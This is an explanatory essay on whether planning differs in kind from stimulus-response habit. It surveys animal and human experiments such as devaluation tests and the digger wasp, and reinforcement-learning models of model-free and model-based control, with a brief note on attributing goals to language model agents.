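# Stimulus-response behaviour, planning and the attribution of agency to AI

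## The question and its main terms

In stimulus-response behaviour, a situation triggers an act through an inborn or learned link, without the use of any representation of the act's results. Planning is choosing a sequence of acts by representing their results before acting. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether the two differ in kind or only in degree, first in animals and people and lately in AI systems too.

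The usual example is a rat in a box with a lever. A light comes on, the rat presses the lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. On one description, past rewards have linked the light to the movement of pressing, so the light now triggers the press. The food created this link but plays no part in causing the press. On the other description, the rat wants food, has learned that pressing produces it, and presses to get it. Both are serious hypotheses about a procedure that researchers use. Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues, for instance, rewarded rats for pressing a lever only while a signal was present.

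As long as light, lever and food keep the same relation to one another, both descriptions predict that the rat will press whenever the light comes on. Watching it press, even a thousand times, therefore does little to show which description is correct. Their predictions differ only when someone changes the arrangement, for example by making the food unwanted and then checking whether the rat presses less.

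A dog that salivates at a tone before a meal might be doing so on purpose, to make the food easier to swallow. *Reward-guided learning beyond dopamine in the nucleus accumbens*, a 2008 review by Yin, Ostlund and Balleine, describes an experiment that tested whether such salivation is purposeful. In 1965 the psychologist Fred Sheffield paired a tone with food but withheld the food whenever a dog salivated during the tone. A dog that salivated to get food should have stopped. Over more than 800 pairings, Sheffield's dogs kept salivating and so lost most of the food they could have had. The link between tone and food controlled the response, and observing the salivation alone would not have revealed this.

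An observer who is sure that a behaviour has a goal can still name the wrong one. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Experiments with artificial lights indicate that the plankton follow light intensity, but the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that varies with light, such as safety from predators. Okasha's general point is that the movements alone are far from enough to determine the goal.

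### Where the contrast comes from

René Descartes argued in the 1630s that animals are machines, whose organs move them much as wheels and weights move a clock. He exempted humans because they use language and can adapt their behaviour to any situation by reasoning. He thus drew the same boundary between reacting and thinking as between animals and people, and the two distinctions have been hard to separate since.

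Around 1890 the physiologist Jacques Loeb gave the machine view a specific mechanism in the tropism, a movement that an outside force such as light imposes on an organism. On his account, a moth flies to a lamp because of how light affects its muscles, not because it wants to be there. When light falls more strongly on one eye than on the other, the imbalance changes the muscle tension on one side of the body, and the moth turns until both eyes receive equal light. It then flies straight ahead, which takes it towards the lamp.

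Loeb's example of the moth involves no learning, but the American psychologist Edward Thorndike extended the approach to learned behaviour in experiments published in 1898. He shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a catch, and he timed their escapes. The times fell gradually over many trials, with little sign of the sudden improvement one would expect if a cat had understood how the catch worked. Thorndike generalised from such results to the law of effect, which holds that satisfaction after a response strengthens the tie between situation and response, while discomfort weakens it. The reward strengthens this tie but is not part of it, so the law can explain the cat's behaviour as a response to the sight of the box, without assuming that the cat thinks about getting out.

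The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule that favoured such explanations. The rule, whose best-known wording the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces to 1894, is that nobody should explain an act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Morgan's own dog is the standard example. The dog opened a garden gate so deftly that a visitor would have credited it with insight, but Morgan had watched it learn the trick through a long series of approximations, as New World Encyclopedia's *C. Lloyd Morgan* recounts. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan held that association from sense-experience could explain all but a very small part of what animals do.

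*Morgan's Canon* (2019), an encyclopedia entry, describes Morgan's canon as a guide for choosing among rival explanations and says it has been misrepresented for at least twelve decades. Writers after Morgan often took it for a ban on crediting animals with minds. When two explanations fit the facts, the canon gives a researcher grounds to prefer the simpler one, though that explanation may still be false. An experiment that distinguishes between them makes the canon unnecessary.

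Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, collected experiments of that sort in a 1948 article. In one, from 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, another from the third day, and the last from the seventh. The two groups fed later seemed to learn little while the maze held no food, but their errors dropped steeply in the days just after they first found some. If reward builds the links between stimulus and response, these rats should have formed almost none before they found food. Blodgett called the effect latent learning.

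Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran what Tolman considered the best experiment of this kind. For seven days, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right and the thirsty rats went right, although both groups had had the same training.

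Tolman's colleagues also trained rats to take a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that if the rats had learned only which movements led to food, they should have taken the paths most like the old one, but they favoured a path that pointed towards the food.

These results are strong evidence that rats acquire more than links built by reward, but weaker evidence that they plan. Yin and colleagues warn that mazes are an especially risky way to test for planning, because a rat may simply approach a landmark it has learned to associate with food, without knowing what its own movements cause. In the blocked-path maze, a lamp shone along the last stretch of the trained route, so a rat drawn to the lamp could have headed in much the same direction as one following a mental map.

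Tolman called what the rats had acquired a "cognitive map", and textbooks now present this as the moment when psychology readmitted inner representations. Delmore (2025) disputes this account in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*. Tolman scarcely mentioned the maps in the remaining twelve years of his career, and he described his theoretical models as "merely an aid to thinking". Delmore reads him as pursuing an old quarrel among behaviourists about how much psychology should defer to physiology. Neither reading weakens the experimental evidence, but Tolman is a poor authority for the claim that a rat literally carries a map in its head.

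### The digger wasp

Much of the argument in philosophy and cognitive science has relied on the example of a wasp. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the threshold of her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. She drags it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again. The experimenter moves the cricket forty times, and she responds the same way each time.

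The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent, and contrasted it with what people feel they are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett first quoted the passage in 1973, as an example of behaviour with a mechanistic explanation. In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, he uses the wasp to illustrate a worry about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

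*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the evidence was mixed from the beginning. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who reported the test in 1879, saw one wasp repeat her routine forty times. He then tried a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Wasps in a third place kept repeating the routine. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* around 1900, and she dragged the prey straight in the fifth time she found it moved. The next day she did so after four displacements, and on the last day only after she had put the prey at the door and run inside seven times. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, reports the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

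Jane Brockmann's 1985 study, the most systematic test that Keijzer found, used 31 wasps and fifteen displaced positions for the prey. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating it and drew the prey in from a displaced position, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also saw a use for the repetition, since prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily jam in the tunnel. In the 1950s, Walter Teschner had noticed that some wasps of a related genus go inside to turn round, so for them the supposedly pointless inspection is part of getting the prey in.

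None of this shows that wasps plan. A wasp that skips the visit on the fifth trial may have worked something out, or repetition may have weakened one response and allowed another to take over. Keijzer's history does, however, remove the standard proof that an insect's seemingly purposeful behaviour is revealed as a fixed routine as soon as someone interferes. Keijzer suggests that the story grips people because the experimenter takes complete control of the wasp, which switches off an intuitive sense of watching an agent. If so, part of the story's appeal comes from how people detect agents and has little to do with wasps.

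### Three things "differ in kind" can mean

People who say that planning differs in kind from reacting may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

One claim is about internal process. In model-free control, a system chooses acts using values it has learned from past reward, without predicting what each act will lead to. In model-based control, it uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible acts and values those results when it chooses. These computations differ even when they produce the same movement. On Louise Barrett's account, as relayed by Okasha, *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view when they take long detours to reach prey they can no longer see, although they appear to plan the route.

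Another claim concerns sensitivity to consequences. In animal psychology, an action is goal-directed if it depends both on the animal knowing what the action causes and on its currently wanting that result. A habit is a learned stimulus-response link that persists when the animal no longer wants the outcome. An experimenter can test for this difference without examining the brain, and the answer can come in degrees, since an animal that no longer wants the outcome may press a lever a tenth less often or stop altogether.

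The third claim is about standing, meaning whether an agent can answer for an act by giving reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, separates acts that happen because they are in fact reasonable from acts that happen because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Someone who runs for the last bus as it is about to leave has a clear purpose. But there may be no answer to whether the runner hoped to reach the door in time or to catch the driver's eye, because the runner never considered it. Butterfill groups rats and infants with this runner because they act for purposes but show no sign of thinking about reasons as reasons.

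A system can satisfy one of the three claims but not another. A chess program searches through future positions before it moves, so it literally satisfies the process claim, but nobody holds it answerable for a bad sacrifice. So the question of whether the difference is one of kind or degree has no single answer until someone specifies which difference is in dispute.

The word "goal" is similarly ambiguous. Okasha points out that the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel used "goal-directed" broadly enough to cover an insect's flight towards light. Researchers on animal minds use the same flight as an example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, because they reserve the term for acts that stem from something like a belief and a desire.

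### Processes and species

The distinction between reacting and planning is also separate from the distinction between animals and humans. People act out of habit when they flick a light switch during a power cut or type last year's password, and some animals behave as though they were providing for the future. Finding a habit in a rat or a person during an experiment is therefore weak evidence about what rats or people can do at other times.

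Opinions vary widely on which organisms have goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that there can be no beliefs or desires without language, which would confine goal-directed action in the full sense to humans. The botanist Anthony Trewavas holds that plants are literally intelligent. Okasha gives little weight to arguments that exclude animals in advance. If inner representations cause much of human behaviour, then shared ancestry and similar nervous systems make it reasonable to expect the same of some other species. That seems right, but only experiments can show which species and which of their acts it applies to.

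Three broader terms come up in all these disputes. Deliberation means generating more than one candidate act and comparing them before acting. Some philosophers also require the agent to weigh considerations as reasons for or against each act. An intention is a commitment to an act or result that guides conduct. Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved. Accounts of what agency requires differ so widely that readers learn very little from the bare claim that something "is an agent".

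Developers now apply that last term to products called language model agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools or an environment, so that their outputs are actions whose results return to them as input. Such systems carry out long tasks, write and run software, and try another approach when one fails. People disagree about whether "goal" and "intent" describe them literally. Some think the words refer to something real inside the system, while others think people are projecting human traits onto it, as when they say a moth wants the lamp. Between these views is Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The difficulty with the rat is greater here, because these models learned from text in which people constantly state goals and explain their plans, and a system can reproduce that language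 whether or not it has a plan.

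## Testing whether an act is a habit or is aimed at its outcome

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set a standard for explaining an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. It requires experimental evidence that the animal believes its act will have a certain result, that it wants this result, and that the act is reasonable given both. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) defended the standard against critics who thought it too strict. Heyes and Dickinson argued that people readily explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by its desires, so claims about animal minds will lack credibility until someone specifies when such explanations are unacceptable.

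Dickinson later gave a more technical definition, published in 2016, which Butterfill quotes in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science. An action is goal-directed if it results from two representations working together, one of the causal relation between the action and its outcome and one of how much the animal currently values that outcome. Together they must also make the action reasonable as a means to the goal. A habit doesn't depend on either representation. Butterfill matches the two representations with belief and desire in philosophy, and with subjective probability and preference in decision theory.

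Two experiments follow from the definition. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter changes how much the animal wants the outcome while keeping the act's effects the same. In contingency degradation, the experimenter changes the act's effects while keeping the outcome as desirable as before.

### Outcome devaluation

The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. She then moves the rat to its home cage, where there is no lever, and makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat them until it is full or by following a meal of pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, she returns the rat to the lever and counts its presses while the lever delivers nothing.

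The lever has to be absent when the rat is put off the food. A rat that fell ill while pressing might come to avoid the lever itself, and by Thorndike's law of effect the discomfort would also weaken a habit of pressing. A rat that falls ill in its home cage never experiences pressing and nausea together, so to press less, it has to combine what it learned about pressing with what it later learned about the pellets.

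The experimenter withholds food in the test for a similar reason. If presses still produced pellets, the rat could learn to stop because pressing now led to something unpleasant, without having foreseen that it would. Psychologists call a test without reward an extinction test. Any animal presses less once pressing earns nothing, so a decline in this test means little without a comparison group.

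In an experiment reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then paired illness with the earned food for some rats and with the free food for others, so that each rat developed an aversion to one of the foods. In the extinction test, rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food. A general effect of sickness cannot explain this difference, because both groups had been ill.

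When a rat keeps pressing, the result is harder to interpret, because persistence is evidence of habit only if the experimenter has changed what the animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. If the rats press as before, the researcher might wrongly conclude that they are not pressing for the solution. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that such rats do change their pressing, but only if they have previously had both the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. It seems that a rat has to try a food in its new state before it wants that food more or less.

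### Contingency degradation

The contingency between an act and an outcome is the difference that the act makes to the chance of the outcome. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use the standard measure:

ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

Suppose food arrives in 60 per cent of the seconds in which a rat presses and never at other times. The contingency is 0.6 − 0, or 0.6. The experimenter then adds free food until food is as likely in seconds without a press as in seconds with one. The contingency is now 0.6 − 0.6, or zero, so the rat gains nothing by pressing.

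The food is unchanged, so a decline in pressing should not come from a change in what the rat wants. Presses also lead to food as often as before. According to the law of effect, reward should therefore keep strengthening the link between lever and press, and a rat that presses from habit should carry on. A rat that presses because it knows that pressing produces food has a reason to stop. Withholding the food would not tell the two apart, since a habit also fades when reward ends.

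Free food can reduce pressing for other reasons, such as by filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the food tray. A researcher can control for this by training two acts that earn different foods and then giving away only one of the foods. Fullness and distraction should affect both acts, but only the act that earns the free food has lost its connection to its outcome.

Experimenters can go further and make the act reduce the chance of the outcome. The extreme case is an omission schedule, in which the act cancels the outcome, as salivating did for Sheffield's dogs. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual stimulus that signalled food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the stimulus stopped predicting food and the bird gradually stopped pecking. Food then arrived again, the stimulus became attractive again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through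 this cycle twice in 40 trials.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff argued that an animal in this position might still hold a sensible belief. Chicks in one such experiment kept approaching a food bowl and reached food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the cycle rules this out, because the pigeon returns to pecking after a run of trials in which not pecking brought it food. Someone who believed that pecking produced food would take those trials as evidence against the belief.

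Devaluation and contingency degradation tests can give different results. Molinero and colleagues cite work in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures no longer responded to changes in contingency but still responded to devaluation. Knowing what an act causes and wanting the result are separate conditions, so it makes sense to test for both.

### How practice changes the result

Rats that pass the devaluation test after moderate training can fail it after much more. Christopher Adams reported this effect of overtraining in 1982. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, and that researchers take this as the sign of a habit.

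In 2003 researchers at Cardiff University showed that the same rat can have a goal-directed action in one chamber and a habit in another. Each rat learned to press a lever in each of two easily distinguishable chambers, for food pellets in one and sugar solution in the other. By the end of training it had earned about 500 rewards in one chamber and 50 in the other. Before each test, the rat had an hour to eat or drink as much as it liked of one of the rewards. Rats with intact brains pressed the less practised lever less if they had just had their fill of its reward, but this made no difference to how much they pressed the heavily practised lever.

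The researchers had also damaged part of the frontal cortex in some of the rats before training. Ten rats with damage to the prelimbic area failed to adjust on either lever, even the one they had practised little. Seven rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area adjusted on both, including the lever that intact rats pressed out of habit. Infralimbic damage thus removed the habit and left goal-directed action intact, which would be hard to explain if a habit were just a weak form of goal-directed action. The groups were small, but other experiments showed the same pattern deeper in the brain.

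Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits. On this schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Pressing faster earns little extra, so the rats experience only a weak relation between how much they press and how much they get. After training, nausea put the rats off the sugar. Rats with and without damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum cut their sugar consumption by similar amounts, but only those with the damage also pressed less. Damage to the inner part has the opposite effect and makes habits appear early, according to the review *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*.

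These lesion experiments are good evidence that habit and goal-directed action depend on different processes in a rat's brain, which supports the view that their mechanisms differ in kind. The experiments don't show how each process works or whether the two correspond to model-free and model-based control.

### Habits in people

A professor walks up to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovation, then notices his mistake and heads for another door. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) use this example to introduce the question of how habits and goals share control of behaviour. Most people can think of similar cases, but psychologists have found it surprisingly difficult to create a habit in the laboratory by giving people more practice.

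*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reports the best-known success. The 32 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons when abstract images appeared. One image went with a button that earned M&Ms, another with a button that earned corn chips. Half the participants had two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half had twelve sessions over three days. All then ate one of the foods until they no longer found it pleasant, and returned to the scanner for three minutes of pressing without reward.

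People with one day of training pressed less for the food they had just eaten, but people with three days pressed for it about as much as before. In the three-day group, part of the putamen responded more strongly to the images as training went on. Tricomi and colleagues had predicted this increase because the putamen is the likely human counterpart of the region where damage prevents rats from forming habits.

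De Wit and colleagues then reported five experiments in which more training failed to make behaviour more habitual. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that it would receive no more shocks. A student acting from habit should still have pressed the pedal for that wrist, and more training should have made this more common, but it did not. Versions with loud noise and with a computer task gave the same result, as did two attempts to repeat Tricomi and colleagues' experiment.

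Two later attempts, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training length. In both studies, however, most participants in either group barely changed their pressing after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that the task is so effective at forming habits that a single day is enough.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat their winnings right away. Someone full of chocolate might keep pressing because they want some for later or think the point of the experiment is to get a high score. If so, the procedure had not made the outcome unwanted.

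To test this, they replaced the food with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money. After training, participants read that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Among 107 students, those with three days of training were no more habitual than those with one, and most in both groups pressed less for the picture that now cost them money. Habit-like pressing was more common among people whose ratings suggested they still liked the devalued picture, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The team also reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera and again found more habit-like pressing where devaluation had been less effective.

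The reanalysis was not preregistered, but it seriously weakens the claim that one day of training creates strong habits. The money experiment is also limited, because a message about a sudden loss encourages people to stop and think, which could suppress a habit they have.

Molinero and colleagues tried contingency degradation instead. In their first experiment, 50 students pressed keys to earn coins, practising one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. In the test, pressing still produced coins with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing produced them with a probability of 0.9. Students had pressed in about 90 per cent of the available one-second windows during training, and in the test this fell to 38 per cent for the heavily practised response and 36 per cent for the other. The other two experiments showed no effect of overtraining either. Students also varied widely in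 how they judged the new arrangement, so some who kept pressing may have believed that pressing still worked.

These failures may occur because people form habits but override them when they have time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports experiments that support this. People who had practised one set of responses more heavily were more biased towards them when they answered within about half a second to a second. When they took 2.5 to 3 seconds, the bias largely disappeared. A lasting weakness in goal-directed control would not explain why a short delay reduces the bias so much.

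Time pressure does not solve every measurement problem. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared outcome devaluation with a remapping test, in which people must give a new response to a familiar signal, and found different results. The comparison used separate groups of people and only two possible responses, which makes it hard to tell a habitual slip from a random error.

Longer and more natural practice may also help. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' phones and found less sensitivity to devaluation after longer training. But the people who engaged with the game most, and so had the most practice and reward, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Repetition alone does not seem to determine whether an action becomes a habit.

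### What passing and failing mean

People can fail the main test for goal-directed action, for example by reaching for a closed door or pressing a pedal to prevent a shock that can no longer come. Moderately trained rats can pass it, so the tests cannot be used to rank species. De Wit and colleagues mention that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept making unnecessary responses in an earlier version of the shock experiment. The researchers suspect that this reflects weaker goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits, but one failed test is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

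Failing such a test does not prove that a person does not know the outcome. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a task that had seemed to reveal human habits, and additional tests showed that participants knew about the outcomes and could have used that knowledge to guide their responses.

Passing the test can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Domestic hens have declarative representations*, researchers offered hens two containers with different foods, then fed them one of the foods and watched what they did when the containers were empty. Such a test can show that a hen remembers which food was in which container. But Yin, Ostlund and Balleine's objection to mazes applies here too, since the hen may simply approach the container whose food it still likes.

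A sceptic can make the same complaint about the lever. Perhaps the sight of the lever calls up a representation of pellets, and this representation triggers the press. Once illness has made pellets unattractive, the trigger is weaker and the rat presses less. The rat would then be using a representation of pellets without believing that pressing produces them.

Contingency degradation counts against this simple version, because free pellets don't make the lever a worse reminder of pellets. But the sceptic can propose that associations compete. When food arrives regardless of what the rat does, the rat comes to associate the chamber with food, and the association between pressing and food weakens. Its strength would then follow the contingency quite closely, and the rat would pass both tests.

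Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment can settle such a question, and they defend their criteria as practically useful. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an act could fail the tests and still come from a state with genuine content, such as a predator's image of its prey. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could establish this unless the state produced behaviour that was reasonable given its content. Evolution will have made much unthinking behaviour look reasonable in an animal's normal surroundings, so researchers have to change those surroundings to find out whether it is.

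*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) uses the more careful phrase "belief-like and desire-like" for representations of what is probable and what is valuable. That wording fits the evidence well. A rat that passes both tests has stored information about what pressing leads to, and uses it together with what it now wants. Even if the stored information is called an association, it has the same role here as a belief about means and ends. The tests do not show that the rat could use the information in other kinds of reasoning, or that it could treat its hunger as a reason and question whether it was a good one.

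Butterfill argues that habits exist so that an agent can keep bringing about rewarding outcomes, and that a habitual act is therefore also directed at its outcome. Someone who pours out of habit at the sight of an empty glass is still pouring in order to fill it. The argument relies on a claim about what habits are for, but it is plausible. It implies that having a purpose in this broad sense cannot distinguish goal-directed action from habit.

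An act aimed at its outcome differs from a habit in that the outcome's present value affects whether the animal performs it. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets that make it sick, the purpose of the pressing may still be to get food, even though the rat no longer wants the food.

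## How a brain or a machine computes a plan

A rat that presses a lever less for food it has come to dislike has combined knowledge of what pressing produces with the current value of that food. Reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that deals with learning from reward, includes exact procedures for combining the two, as well as procedures that earn plenty of food without doing so. Distinguishing these two kinds of procedure is the most precise way to state the claim that reacting and planning are different processes.

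The theory describes a task by its states, actions and rewards. A state is a situation, such as standing at the lever with an empty food tray. An action takes the system from one state to another, sometimes only with a certain probability. A reward is a number that measures how good a result is in itself. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, distinguishes reward from value with the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding still has a high value because it is a step towards drinking. The value of an action in a given state, written Q, is the total future reward the system can expect after taking it.

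The designer of a machine decides what counts as a reward. An animal isn't given a reward score, so its brain has to turn sensations such as the taste of an apple into something that works like one. Haas notes that researchers still disagree about how this happens.

### Storing values and working them out

Model-free control keeps one number for each action in each state and corrects it with experience. For an action that ends the task straight away, the correction is:

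new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

Here r is the reward received. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes the stored value. The prediction error is r minus the old Q, so the value rises when the reward is better than expected and falls when it is worse.

Many actions pay off only after further actions. A common solution, temporal-difference learning, adds the stored value of the state that the action led to:

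new Q = old Q + α(r + value of next state − old Q)

Haas borrows an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in which someone predicts on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday. If the chance has dropped to 60 per cent by Tuesday, she can lower Monday's figure then instead of waiting until Saturday to correct it. In the same way, reaching a promising state raises the value of the action that led there, even before any reward arrives. In the mid-1990s, researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely matched this kind of learning, and neuroscientists have used the theory widely since.

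Model-based control stores a map of the task, which records where each action leads and what reward each state holds. As Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, put it, this method uses experience indirectly, to build a model of how states follow one another. When it has to choose, the system calculates each action's value from the map:

Q(state, action) = Σ P(next state | state, action) × value of next state

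If the task ends in the next state, the value of that state is its reward. Otherwise it is the value of the best action available there, which the system finds by applying the same formula again.

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, use the example of a rat that presses a lever to release food and then puts its head into a tray to get it. If the food is worth 1, then once it is in the tray, entering the tray is worth 1 and pressing the lever again is worth 0, because it leads to nothing. The first press is also worth 1, because it leads to a state where the best action is worth 1. A model-free system can arrive at the same value for the press, but it stores only the number, with no record of the food or the steps in between.

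### When the food loses its value

Suppose lever A delivers food worth 10 and lever B delivers water worth 4. Two systems have learned these values, one by each method, and both choose A. Later, away from the levers, the food makes both ill, and its value falls to 0.

The model-based system looks up the outcome of A, which is food, and multiplies by the food's new worth. A is now worth 0 and B is still worth 4, so the system presses B next, without having to try A again.

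The model-free system still has 10 stored for A. It can lower this number only by pressing A and getting a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.2, each such press removes a fifth of what remains:

| Presses of A since the change | Stored value of A | Stored value of B | Next choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 8.00 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 6.40 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 5.12 | 4 | A |
| 4 | 4.10 | 4 | A |
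| 5 | 3.28 | 4 | B |

The system changes levers only after five worthless presses. A learning rate of 0.5 would cut this to two, and one of 0.05 would raise it to eighteen. Even with a learning rate of 1, the maximum, the system has to make one worthless press of A before it switches.

The system can't simply correct its stored value when the food goes bad, and Drummond and Niv (2024) explain why in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*. A stored value is a sum of everything the system expects to follow an action, and the sum doesn't show which part came from food. They compare this with hearing that a road is closed. A driver with a map can plan another route at once, but a driver with only stored values has to reach the roadblock first.

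Looking ahead is flexible but takes a lot of computation. With two actions available at every step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps and more than a million of twenty. Using a stored value avoids this calculation, and after enough experience in a stable environment it leads to equally good choices. Drummond and Niv therefore reject the idea that habits are irrational. In their view, an animal uses both methods to pursue the same rewards, and the better one depends on how much time and experience the animal has.

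### How two methods could share control

If a brain uses both methods, it needs some way to settle disagreements between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that it relies on whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. In their simulation, each method produces a probability distribution over the action's possible values, and the program uses the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance. Uncertainty in this sense is different from risk. If a lever is known to give a reward exactly half the time, its value is certain, even though the result of the next press is unpredictable.

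The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. In the model-free controller, information about a reward passes back through the stored values step by step, so the estimates are poor early in training. The model-based controller applies each new observation to the whole map at once, so it learns more from limited experience. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step it looks ahead adds some error to its calculation that practice does not remove.

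In the simulated lever task, the model-free controller therefore took over the lever press after long training, while the model-based controller kept control of entering the tray, which was one step closer to the food. When two actions earned different rewards, the simulated animal had less experience of each action, and the model-based controller kept control of both.

Rats show some of the same pattern. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested on a full stomach, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. It seems that habit can control the start of a sequence of actions and the value of the outcome can control its end, all within a few seconds. Drummond and Niv compare this with chess players, who in the middle of a game mostly rely on a sense of which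 positions are good and calculate all the relevant moves only near the end.

But the support for the theory is uneven. Daw and colleagues were explaining a qualitative pattern and did not try to fit the numbers closely. They relied partly on a finding that heavily trained rats remain sensitive to devaluation when entering the food tray, but this result was statistically significant only in data pooled from several groups, including rats with brain damage. No one has established where in the brain the arbitration takes place.

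The theory predicts that practice makes a simple action habitual, but researchers have found this hard to show in people. Several of the human experiments paired two responses with two different rewards. The theory predicts that people keep planning for longer under those conditions, so these results are weaker evidence against it.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes the task once and then tests the result. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) wanted evidence from every trial, so in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* they designed a task in which the two methods predict different choices even when nothing changes suddenly.

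Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. Each round began with a choice between two options, marked with Tibetan characters that had no meaning in the task. One option led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, and each option's chance of paying out money changed slowly throughout the experiment.

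Suppose someone picks the option that usually leads to a pink screen, lands on a blue screen by chance, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the first choice, because a win followed it. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the blue screen's value, so it becomes more likely to pick the other option, which leads to blue more often.

If both screens start with a value of 0.5 and the win raises blue to 0.6, the option that usually leads to pink is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53. The other option is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. The model-based learner should therefore switch to the other option, even though its last choice ended in a win.

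| Last round | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

The players' choices showed both tendencies. They were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, but the effect of winning also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that blended the two methods, the median weight was 61 per cent for model-free values and 39 per cent for model-based ones. The weights varied a good deal from person to person.

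The researchers also scanned the players' brains during the task. They expected the ventral striatum, a region that many studies had linked to reward prediction errors, to reflect model-free values alone. Instead, it reflected a mixture of model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched those in the players' choices. This result challenges the idea that the two systems are fully separate, which Daw had helped to propose.

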